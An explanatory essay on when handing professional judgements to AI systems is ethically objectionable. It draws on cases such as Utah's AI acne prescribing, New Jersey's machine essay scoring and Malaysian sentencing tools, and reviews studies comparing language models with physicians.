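# When delegating professional judgement to AI systems is ethically objectionable

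## What it means to hand a professional judgement to an AI system

A professional judgement is a decision about a particular person or case that calls for trained expertise, discretion and a choice between values. Examples include a doctor choosing a treatment, a teacher marking an essay and a judge passing sentence. Delegating such a judgement to an AI system means letting the system's output settle the decision, either because the rules give the output direct effect or because nobody examines it in practice. Clinics, school authorities and courts now use AI systems in such decisions, and the systems are more accurate than the professionals on a growing number of tasks. The ethical dispute is about when delegation wrongs somebody, and whether it would still do so if the system were better.

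### Four cases

In October 2026 Nolla Health announced that an AI system would prescribe acne treatment to adults in Utah. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and in 10 to 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a first prescription, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). For the first 100 patients, two physicians must independently approve every prescription. From then until the pilot reaches 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, with reviews at least weekly. In the last stage, a physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, plus any case with a side effect or an escalation. The targets for moving to the next stage include 95 per cent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and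 the state must consent in writing.

New Jersey has been handing essay marking over to machines for a decade. Around 2016 the state paired one human scorer with one automated scorer on its standardised tests, and a second person read the essay if the two scores were far apart. By 2025 a machine alone scored about 90 per cent of essays, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*. For the new tests of spring 2026, the contractor, Cambium, planned to train its system on human-scored practice tests. Cambium assumed that a quarter of responses would still go to human scorers.

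In Malaysia, magistrates can ask an AI system for a recommended sentence. They enter the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record, and, in drug cases, the quantity of the drug. The system returns a range based on past sentences in the states of Sabah and Sarawak. A survey of Malaysian practice by the University of Oxford (2026) describes one of the earliest cases, *Denis v Public Prosecutor* (2020). The system suggested ten months in prison for possessing 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The magistrate imposed twelve, as a warning to others, and the High Court later reduced the sentence without explaining why.

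The last case concerns a gravely ill patient who can no longer make decisions. Doctors and family must choose between aggressive treatment, which may prolong life but cause pain and dependence, and comfort care, which relieves symptoms and lets the illness take its course. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that often no option is medically superior, and the choice depends on how the patient would have weighed the risks and benefits. Some ethicists therefore propose a "personalised patient preference predictor". This would be a large language model (a text-trained AI system that can answer questions, reason about cases and hold a conversation) tuned on the patient's digital footprint to simulate the choice the patient would make. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, doubts that it would help, because people can directly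 read any real evidence of the patient's wishes in the footprint, and without such evidence the model falls back on what similar people tend to want.

### The parts of a judgement

All four decisions contain the same kinds of work.

| | Gathering the facts | Classifying or predicting | Choosing between values | Communicating and standing behind the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acne prescription | Medical history, images of the skin | How severe the acne is, which drug is likely to work | How much risk of side effects clearer skin is worth | Telling the patient, answering for any harm |
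| Essay | Reading what the pupil wrote | Which score trained markers would give | Whether originality matters more than correctness | Returning the mark and explaining it |
| Sentence | The offence, the offender's record and circumstances | What courts gave in similar cases, the chance of reoffending | Deterrence, desert, mercy, consistency | Pronouncing sentence in court, with reasons |
| Aggressive treatment or comfort care | Diagnosis, and what the patient has said in the past | The chance of recovery, what the patient would choose | Length of life against suffering | Talking with the patient or family, and carrying out the choice |

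An AI system may take over any of these parts without the others. The Malaysian magistrate still gathers the facts and pronounces the sentence, whereas Nolla's app gathers the facts itself. An AI system can even take over at least part of the conversation. Northeastern University (2026) reported its researchers' finding that language models could potentially conduct "serious illness conversations", in which doctor and patient discuss the goals of treatment. Answering for the decision afterwards, when a family wants to know why it was made, is a separate task that takes more than fluent conversation.

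It is easy to confuse prediction with the choice between values. The Malaysian system summarises what courts did in the past. Treating that summary as a recommendation adds the claim that courts should keep doing the same, which no amount of sentencing data can establish. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* makes the same distinction in "substituted judgement", the rule that whoever decides for an incapacitated adult should decide as the patient would have. The rule combines a factual question about what the patient would have chosen with a moral claim that this choice should be decisive. A perfect predictor would answer the factual question but could not show whether the moral claim is right. For example, if the patient would have refused treatment only out of fear of burdening the family, somebody would still have to decide whether that refusal should be binding.

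People who take a language model's output for neutral information may also import its values into their own decisions, according to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026). A school authority that thinks it has handed over only the classifying of essays may therefore also have handed over the judgement of what good writing is. Human professionals are often no clearer about how they weigh considerations. Doctors balance many factors when they judge that further treatment would be futile, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes this balancing as frequently subjective, unstandardised and opaque.

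### Instruments, advice, referral and delegation

A thermometer measures one thing that the doctor has chosen to check, and the doctor decides what to do about the reading. A blood test is much the same, although someone has already chosen the cut-off for a result marked "positive". Using an instrument therefore hands over part of the fact-gathering, and sometimes a little of the classification. With decision support, an AI system proposes an answer to the whole question, such as a diagnosis or a criminal sentence, and the professional considers the proposal as one input but still makes the decision. The professional delegates the judgement when the system's proposal determines the decision.

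*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as also transferring responsibility and accountability. That is a sensible aim for a system designer but a poor test of whether delegation has taken place, because a decision can pass to a machine while responsibility stays with the professional or ends up with nobody. The paper's list of features that should govern how freely one delegates is more useful here. It includes reversibility, how easily anyone can verify the result, and how far success is a matter of preference. For example, an essay can be read again, but nobody can give back two months in prison, and the incapacitated patient will never confirm that the prediction was right.

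Referral to a colleague is the hardest of these practices to tell apart from delegation. A family doctor who sends a patient to a cardiologist lets somebody else decide, and hardly anyone objects. A difference in values cannot be what separates the two, because people already rely on experts whose interests diverge from their own, such as a financial adviser who charges fees the client would rather not pay. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), which gives that example, argues that being willing to delegate *any* decision would require near-perfect agreement in values, while delegating one type of decision can be rational under moderate disagreement if the other party knows enough more. The difference is that the cardiologist takes the patient on, which the AI system does not do. The cardiologist holds a licence, can query the referral, and owes the patient an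 account of what happened. Utah has tried to supply part of this by contract. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla, the company may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs, so an injured patient has someone to sue but still no clinician who took on the case.

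Delegating to an AI system can also be compared with the way legislatures routinely delegate decisions to expert agencies. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) draws the terms of such delegation from American administrative law: a limited purpose, a guiding principle set in advance, and perhaps some matters that nobody may delegate at all. Nolla's permission is similarly limited, covering one condition that the company describes as well understood and low risk.

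### When approval becomes a formality

The usual safeguard against unwanted delegation is a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve the AI system's decision before it takes effect. The first stage of the Nolla pilot works this way. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) contrasts a human in the loop with a human "on" the loop, who supervises the system without taking part in each decision. An AI system is autonomous here when its decisions take effect without a professional approving the individual case. Nolla's system becomes autonomous in this sense at the second stage, even though a physician later reads every file.

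A person can hold the right to approve a decision without actually making it. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the sign-off. This can happen without anyone choosing it, when cases arrive faster than the reviewer can read them, the recommendations are mostly right, and disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other available evidence. *The social consequences of AI delegation* argues that, to prevent this shift, a reviewer needs enough time, information, incentive and mental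 engagement to contest the output.

An earlier Utah pilot shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether an arrangement hands the judgement to the AI. Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page classes as routine administrative work fit for "safely delegating". In the first phase, doctors still reviewed the renewals. They agreed with 91 per cent of the system's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which also quotes a company founder as saying that doctors were in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work". Agreement would be high if the system were good and the doctors careful, but also if the doctors were inattentive. In the remaining cases the reviewers asked for more information,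 which is better evidence that they were reading. Even so, they judged each renewal on information that the AI had gathered, and Aghion and Tirole locate real authority in control of the information.

Malaysia's magistrates seem to have kept more of their own judgement. SoyaCincau's *AI is already being tested in Malaysian courts* (2022) reports an analysis by the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, which found that judges followed the recommended sentence in only a third of cases and otherwise went above or below it. On those figures, the system did serve as decision support, as it was labelled, though a judge who departs from a recommendation may still choose a sentence closer to it than they otherwise would have.

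### What three ethical theories ask of an act

Consequentialism holds that an act is right if its consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative. Utilitarianism, the best-known version, counts only gains and losses in well-being, and counts everyone's equally. Who or what makes a decision matters only if it affects the consequences. A utilitarian would compare Nolla's prescriptions with what patients would otherwise get, which for some is a long wait and for others no treatment. Kimani (2026), in *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, explains the appeal of AI on this view (fewer errors, wider coverage, no fatigue) but objects that a patient may receive technically successful treatment and still feel unseen. Utilitarians can count that feeling as a loss of well-being, but they have more trouble accounting for a supposed wrong that leaves nobody worse off.

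Deontology holds that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the best results, because they breach a duty or violate a right. Kant, its most influential source, required that we always treat people as ends and never merely as means. The theory can be used to argue both for and against handing judgement to AI. Treating like cases alike is a duty, and David Wong, then the senior judge of Sabah and Sarawak, defended the sentencing system by saying it would bring consistency, as SoyaCincau (2020) reported. Kimani replies that duty-based ethics presupposes agents whom others can hold responsible, which an AI system is not, and that nobody can write out in advance everything duty will require.

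In virtue ethics, the right act is the one a person of good character would perform. Such a person needs practical wisdom, which is the ability, learned by experience, to see what a situation calls for. Virtue ethicists look beyond a judgement to the person who makes it or declines to make it. They would judge two teachers differently if both sent the same essays to the same AI system, one out of boredom and the other from an honest belief that marking while tired is unfair to pupils. Kimani cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who applies virtue ethics to the people and institutions that build and deploy AI rather than to the machines.

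Kimani prefers care ethics, which starts from relationships of dependence. Its questions are whether somebody notices a need, takes responsibility for it, meets it competently and pays attention to how the person in need responds.

### What makes a delegation objectionable

Calling a delegation objectionable may mean that it is wrong all things considered, or only that there is a pro tanto reason against it, one that counts but can be outweighed. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to drive an injured stranger to hospital acts rightly, but the promise still counted, and the friend deserves an explanation. Similarly, a state might be right to score essays by machine and still owe something to the pupils who do badly. Steve Beatty, president of New Jersey's largest teachers' union, has asked that failing scores go back to a person. One can accept that demand without thinking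 that machine scoring is wrong.

It also matters whose complaint it is. The person judged has the most obvious one. The professional may also have one, since a clinician can be blamed for failures that began in the design of a system, a position Kimani describes with Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone". The public has an interest in how its courts and schools decide, which can remain even if the defendant and the magistrate are both content. Consent therefore doesn't settle every complaint. Nolla's patients consent, which may resolve their own complaint but not the other two. Defendants and schoolchildren are rarely in a position to refuse.

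The most important distinction for the future of the practice is between contingent objections, which would disappear if the facts changed, and in-principle objections, which would remain even if the AI system decided as well as the best human expert, or better. Real complaints tend to mix the two. A Malaysian defence lawyer quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Robojudges push alarm buttons in Malaysia* (2022) argued both that the recommended sentence was too harsh and that using AI in the courts was unconstitutional, because the criminal procedure code made no provision for it. A better system would resolve the first objection. It would not resolve the second, but a change in the law might, so that objection is contingent too. Simon Chesterman of AI Singapore, a national research programme, said that "a judge should not outsource discretion to an opaque algorithm". This objection is contingent if the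 problem is opacity, which a transparent system would remove, but it is one of principle if judges should keep their discretion however transparent the algorithm is.

To test whether delegating a judgement to an AI system is objectionable in itself, we can assume for the sake of argument that its verdict is at least as good as the best expert's, and see which objections remain. While the system still makes mistakes, they are reason enough to object, and nobody can tell whether there is any other reason. Kimani describes a robot that calms an agitated patient with dementia, exactly as its makers intended. Kimani still thinks something is missing, because no person did the work of caring. Whether or not that is right, improving the robot would not answer this objection.

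The concession covers only the content of the verdict (the same ten months, the same mark, the same choice of comfort care), not how anyone arrived at it. Someone who thinks a sentence is fully just only if a human being imposed it could refuse a broader concession, because no machine's sentence could then be as good and the test would be circular. An objector can still argue that how the verdict was reached matters, but has to explain why it matters to the person who serves the ten months.

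## How accurate AI is at professional work, and what the tests measure

Researchers were comparing professionals with mechanical methods long before modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a parolee would reoffend. The two did equally well in about half of the studies, the formula did better in the others, and no sound study clearly favoured the clinician. In 2000 *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, by William Grove and colleagues, pooled 136 such studies and found that mechanical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. The mechanical methods did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the professionals did so in 6 to 16 per cent.

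Formulas of this kind combined information that people had already gathered and coded. Each was used to answer a single question, usually one whose correct answer later became known. Language models now interview patients, suggest diagnoses and recommend treatments. To show that a model does this work better than a doctor, researchers must first decide what counts as a correct answer.

### Four meanings of "more accurate"

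Researchers call the answer they treat as correct the reference standard, and it is often the verdict of experts. Experts can give a verdict on almost any case, but their errors become part of the standard, so a system is marked wrong when it is right and the experts are not. The acne pilot in Utah has this problem because one of its targets is 95 per cent agreement with physicians. A system would meet that target if it shared all the physicians' mistakes, but could miss it if it were much better than they are.

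A fact that emerges later, such as a biopsy result, can show that the AI system and the experts were both wrong, but only if somebody checks. If a doctor and an AI system both miss a disease and nobody orders a test, the mistake may never be discovered.

Researchers can also check whether care followed official guidelines, for instance whether a patient with a dangerous infection got antibiotics in time, which is easy to count from medical records. But guidelines describe what is best for most patients, so following them helps only if they are sound and suit the particular patient.

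"More accurate" can mean that patients live longer or recover more often. A consequentialist cares most about this kind of accuracy, but it is the hardest to establish because recovery depends on much besides the doctor's judgement.

Some studies use more than one standard. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, compared the care plans that health workers at two Nigerian clinics wrote before and after feedback from a language model. They assessed the plans using both laboratory tests and the judgement of on-site physicians, who did not know which plans were written after the feedback.

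### Language models against physicians

The most prominent recent comparison of AI with physicians, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026), tested OpenAI's o1 models on several kinds of case. One set consisted of 143 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which are difficult cases with an established diagnosis. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3 per cent of these cases, and its first suggestion was correct in 52 per cent. On a subset of 101 cases, it did better than a physician baseline from an earlier study. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, the model's median score was 89 per cent, against 34 per cent for physicians using conventional resources.

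The second of these results depends much more on expert opinion. The questions about what to do next have no established answer, so the researchers used scoring rubrics that 25 physicians had helped develop by consensus. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, an eLetter by allenlimd, disputes that the model's superiority explains the 55-point gap. One reason for doubt is that a rubric that gives points for each item rewards long answers. A language model can easily list every test and precaution, whereas a physician tends to stop at what seems important. In a real clinic, each extra test costs money and some do harm.

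The model was not clearly better on every test. At triage, the first quick assessment of urgency, it was not significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses a doctor must not miss. Its lead on six unpublished diagnostic cases, which could not have been in its training data, could also have been due to chance.

The same team's emergency-room experiment comes closer to practice (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, 2024 preprint). The team randomly selected patients admitted through a Boston hospital's emergency room over two weeks, and the published analysis covers 76 of them. For each patient, the model and two attending physicians in internal medicine read the record as it stood at three points in time, and each time listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians, who had already determined the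 final diagnosis from the whole record, including follow-up visits, scored the lists without knowing which came from the model. When asked to guess, they mostly said they could not tell. The table shows how often each list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Moment | Model (o1) | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
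| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The differences were statistically significant at the first two moments. The model was therefore most useful when the least information was available, which is also when a wrong guess can waste the most time.

This standard is stronger than a panel's opinion of a written case, because the graders knew what later tests and visits had shown. But deciding whether a suggestion is "very close" to the final diagnosis takes judgement, and the two graders gave the same score only 54 per cent of the time before they resolved their differences. The sample also contained only people ill enough to be admitted to hospital, so the results don't show how the model would have dealt with the many patients who can safely go home, or how many needless scans its longer lists of suspected diagnoses would have caused.

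Above all, the model worked from what nurses and doctors had written, which by the later moments included the treating doctors' own reasoning. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to the press release's phrase "emergency room decisions" because the task was to produce a second opinion on the diagnosis, "not real-time decision-making or patient management". Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues make much the same point themselves, noting that emergency doctors mostly have to decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately.

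The result still holds for the task tested. The first o1 model dates from September 2024 and its successors are stronger, so the figures probably understate how well AI can now diagnose from a written record. They provide much less evidence of how well it can obtain the facts that go into that record.

### Taking the history

Google built AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) to question patients itself. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Tao Tu and colleagues compared it with 20 primary care physicians on 159 scenarios in which trained actors played the patients by text chat. According to a summary in *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026), physicians judged AMIE's diagnoses more accurate, and the patient-actors preferred its conversation. Using actors makes accuracy easier to measure, because the researchers know the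 diagnosis in advance. However, text chat suits a language model better than it suits doctors, who are used to seeing and examining their patients.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, then tried AMIE on 100 real patients at a Boston primary care clinic. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment, while a physician watched over a video link and could stop the session, though none had to be stopped. Eight weeks after the appointment, the researchers took the final diagnosis from the patient's chart. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included it in 90 per cent of cases, and its top three suggestions in 75 per cent. Evaluators who did not know whether AMIE or a doctor had produced the diagnoses and treatment plans rated AMIE's about as highly overall as the doctors', but found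 the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

The doctors had received AMIE's transcript, including its list of possible diagnoses, before they saw the patient, so the diagnosis in the chart was not fully independent of AMIE's suggestions, and the doctors' results were not those of doctors working alone. Clinic staff had also already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded mental health complaints, known pregnancies and anyone whose main language was not English. The study is good evidence that AMIE can take a useful history from an adult with one ordinary complaint, but weaker evidence about whether AMIE or the doctor is the better diagnostician.

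Meincke and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro run whole cases in a simulator that medical students practise on, where the user must decide, under time pressure, which tests to order and when to treat. Over four cases, including a stroke and a pneumonia, the AI matched or exceeded the results of more than 14,000 student runs on completion rate, time taken and diagnostic accuracy. It talked to the virtual patient less than the students or an expert emergency physician did. A user can complete a case in the simulator without those conversations, so the completion rate does not measure whether a real patient would have felt informed or consulted.

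### Breast screening

The accuracy of breast screening can be checked against later diagnoses rather than anyone's opinion of a written case, because a cancer that screening missed is often found before the next appointment. Doctors call these interval cancers. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to either the usual screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening in which an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them.

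Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was at most 20 per cent higher than the rate without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening met the criterion because the upper limit was below 1.20. The interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

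Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening clears, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* summarises earlier results from the trial, which showed 44 per cent less reading work for radiologists and 29 per cent more cancers detected.

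Researchers calculate sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers. Finding more cancers at screening therefore raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same, and on the trial's figures the extra detections account for most of the increase. Some of the extra cancers may have been dangerous ones caught early. Others may have been slow-growing tumours that would never have caused the woman problems, in which case she was treated without benefit. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48), which favours the first explanation, but the numbers are small and the trial reports them only descriptively.

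MASAI is excellent evidence for the arrangement it tested, in which at least one radiologist read every image and the AI decided whether a second radiologist needed to read it too. A health service that wanted to remove both radiologists would need a different trial.

### Better care on paper

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Sumant Ranji responds to a JAMA commentary which predicts that AI working alone will soon give the best medical care. Health researchers traditionally assess quality by structures (staff and equipment), processes (what clinicians do) and outcomes (what happens to patients). Over decades of attempts to improve care, hospitals have often improved the processes they measured without making patients any better off. Ranji warns that many of the studies cited to show that AI can outperform doctors measure single processes, such as choosing a test or making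 a diagnosis, and that much of this evidence comes from simulated patients.

Ranji's example is a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a language model built into the medical record. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the consultations were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the AI, with odds about 1.7 times as high for both. But among the 9,347 patients in the main analysis, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of the AI group and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the AI group, but the difference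 was not statistically significant.

The gap has several possible explanations. Failures were rare, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Clinicians also fully followed only about a fifth of the serious alerts that experts examined, so the trial tested the effect of offering advice more than the effect of following it. The AI may also have improved the notes more than the care. Among patients with a fever, for instance, clinicians used antibiotics correctly no more often with the AI than without it.

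A smaller trial of an AI tool for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had a similar result. According to Clinical Trials Arena, 82.9 per cent of physicians with the tool complied with SEP-1, an American quality measure for sepsis treatment, compared with 70.1 per cent of those without it. The trial found no significant effect on admissions to intensive care or on deaths within 30 days. With 301 patients, it could have detected only a very large effect on deaths.

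Better prediction sometimes saves lives. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports a randomised trial of AI alerts for electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) in which 0.2 per cent of high-risk patients in the alert group died of cardiac causes, against 2.4 per cent in the control group. The confidence interval is very wide, so the benefit could be anywhere from moderate to enormous. High-risk patients in the alert group also received more intensive care. This suggests that a gain in accuracy is likely to help a patient only if the system identifies someone the staff would have overlooked and the staff then have an effective treatment to give.

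### When patients do the asking

Many people now consult a language model about their health without a clinician. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms. The researchers asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in one or two of the scenarios. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used their usual methods at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

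When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 per cent, and the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high as theirs. People with a model did no better or worse than the control group at choosing what to do next, and both groups were wrong more often than right. The models alone chose correctly only 56.3 per cent of the time, so many people would have got poor advice even if the models had done as well in conversation as they did alone.

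In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, partly because users left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users also did little better than chance at choosing among the models' suggestions, which averaged 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct. Two people described the same brain haemorrhage in similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

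One objection to the study by Bean and colleagues is that its participants were not ill. Someone with a real headache can say how it feels and whether it came on suddenly, while a participant has only a written description and less reason to care about the answer. Bean and colleagues used invented cases to avoid putting anyone at risk and to give every group comparable tasks, and they accept that their participants did not feel the urgency of a real emergency. It is hard to say which way this biased the results. Fear might make a patient more careful or less coherent, and real patients don't start with a written summary of the relevant facts.

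In *Medical chatbots*, Lumley (2026), a biostatistician, rejects the related complaint that it was unfair to judge the models on incomplete information. Lumley points out that doctors, lawyers and plumbers all have to learn what to ask people who don't know which details matter. On this view, the missing information was partly the model's failure. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) makes a similar criticism of standard medical tests. The cases in these tests have already been put into medical form, so the tests don't measure whether a model can turn a patient's own story into such a case.

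Written cases can also make a model look worse than it is. The same paper cites an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects that the cases were written with a precision "no patient produces", down to the exact number of inhaler uses, and that the model could not ask questions. It argues that a test's format partly determines how often a model appears to fail.

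The doctor Helen Salisbury (2026), in *AI medical chatbots*, compares the gap that Bean and colleagues found to the gap between how a drug performs in a test tube and how it performs in a patient. On that analogy, the dispute needs a trial in which people describe their own symptoms. Google researchers have since run one. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five versions of an AI interviewer. Later, 1,228 of them reported a diagnosis from a clinician. The AI's list of five possibilities included that diagnosis in about 78 per cent of cases. Clinicians who read the same conversations did significantly worse, although they might have asked better questions if they had conducted the interviews themselves. The participants' reports may also have been mistaken.

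These results fit those of Bean and colleagues better than they first appear to. The AI was considerably less accurate when users led the conversation, as they do with ordinary chatbots, than when it had to ask questions. This supports the diagnosis of the first loss and shows a way to reduce it. Whether the second loss persists is unknown, because Breda and colleagues scored the AI's list and did not test whether people drew the right conclusion from it. The closest comparison for the 78 per cent is the 66 to 73 per cent of conversations in which the older models in Bean's study mentioned a relevant condition, although the two studies used different standards.

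For a patient who would otherwise see a doctor, the relevant figure is the accuracy of the whole arrangement, including whoever supplies the facts and whoever acts on the answer. This does not always count against delegation. Utah's acne app asks fixed questions and takes its own images, which should reduce the accuracy lost when patients supply the facts. It also issues the prescription itself, so the patient does not have to choose from a list of suggestions. But removing that choice also removes the patient's chance to notice a mistake, and some participants in Bean and colleagues' study did steer a model away from an error.

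### Choices that have no answer key

Every result so far depends on there being a right answer, such as whether a woman has breast cancer. The choice between aggressive treatment and comfort care for a gravely ill patient depends on what the patient wants, and none of the four standards settles it. Experts can say what each treatment is likely to do, but their agreement that most people would accept it is not evidence that this patient should. Later events do not settle the choice either, because a patient who chose comfort care and died a month later did not necessarily make a mistake, and nobody can observe what would have happened under aggressive treatment. Guidelines can require a doctor to ask about the patient's goals, and an auditor can check that the doctor asked, but neither can supply the goals. Ranking the outcomes requires deciding how many weeks of life are worth how much pain.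 Two patients with the same prognosis can reasonably decide differently, and a test with a single correct answer would have to mark one of them wrong.

The o1 model's score of 89 per cent was based partly on questions of this kind. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*, the management cases ranged from antibiotics to goals of care and end-of-life conversations. Peter Brodeur told the magazine that such reasoning involves "subjective factors" as well as objective ones. Experts can reasonably agree on how to conduct a conversation about dying, and a model that meets their criteria has learned something valuable. But the score measures how well an answer matched the experts' rubric, so it cannot show that a particular patient received the right treatment.

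Some parts of these decisions have a reference standard. Researchers can test whether an AI system predicts survival accurately, whether the patient understood the options and whether the final plan matches the patient's stated goals. The closest thing to a standard for the whole decision is the informed choice of a patient who is able to decide. But people often work out what they want while discussing it, and the way someone presents the options can change what they choose. If an AI system helped to form the patient's preference, the patient's agreement with its recommendation is poor evidence that the recommendation was right.

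Most professional decisions, including essay marks and prison sentences, depend partly on facts and partly on value judgements. Even a screening programme has to decide how many false alarms it will accept for each additional cancer found. That question did not arise in MASAI only because specificity was the same in both groups. In the emergency-room study, the main measure counted every missed diagnosis equally, although missing a heart attack is far worse than missing gout. A different weighting could change the size of the model's lead, and perhaps which of two systems scores higher, even if their predictions stayed the same.

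## When a professional should defer to the AI and when to override it

Even when an AI system is more accurate than doctors on average, a doctor who disagrees with it about a particular patient has to decide whether to override it or defer to it. To defer is to adopt the system's verdict because of its source, without judging the matter independently. Philosophers have long debated when laypeople should defer to human experts, and *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies that debate to AI.

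### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Lange begins with preemption, a view that Linda Zagzebski and others have defended for human experts. On this view, the verdict of a recognised authority should replace one's own reasons on the question. So if a doctor thinks a shadow on a scan is harmless and a proven system classifies it as cancer, the doctor should drop their own opinion altogether.

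The main argument for preemption is based on the system's track record. The system is right more often than the doctor, and the doctor wants to be right as often as possible. Giving the doctor's own opinion some weight changes the decision only when it leads the doctor to reject the system's answer, and then the doctor is relying on the less reliable source. So the doctor will be right most often by always adopting the system's answer. Preemption also guards against double counting. If the system has already taken the patient's fever into account, a doctor who treats the fever as a further reason gives it too much weight.

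Lange objects that even a very reliable system can miss something that a less expert user knows. The system's success makes this more dangerous, because users come to assume that it has considered everything. Human experts often hesitate or contradict themselves when a question exceeds their knowledge, but an AI system may give no such warning. A doctor who replaces their own reasons with a system's unexplained verdict also has no grounds for their conclusion. This last objection applies more to an image classifier than to a language model, which readily gives reasons, although those reasons may not be what produced its answer.

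Lange therefore prefers a total-evidence view, on which the system's verdict is one weighty reason to combine with the user's others. Users should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error.
3. A human expert or another AI system of comparable reliability disagrees.
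4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, Lange says, the user should defer. This makes the view closer to preemption than its name suggests, because if none of the four conditions holds, the doctor's own reading of the scan has no effect on what happens to the patient. That reading will not usually satisfy the third condition, since a doctor who is much less accurate than the system is not a comparably reliable authority.

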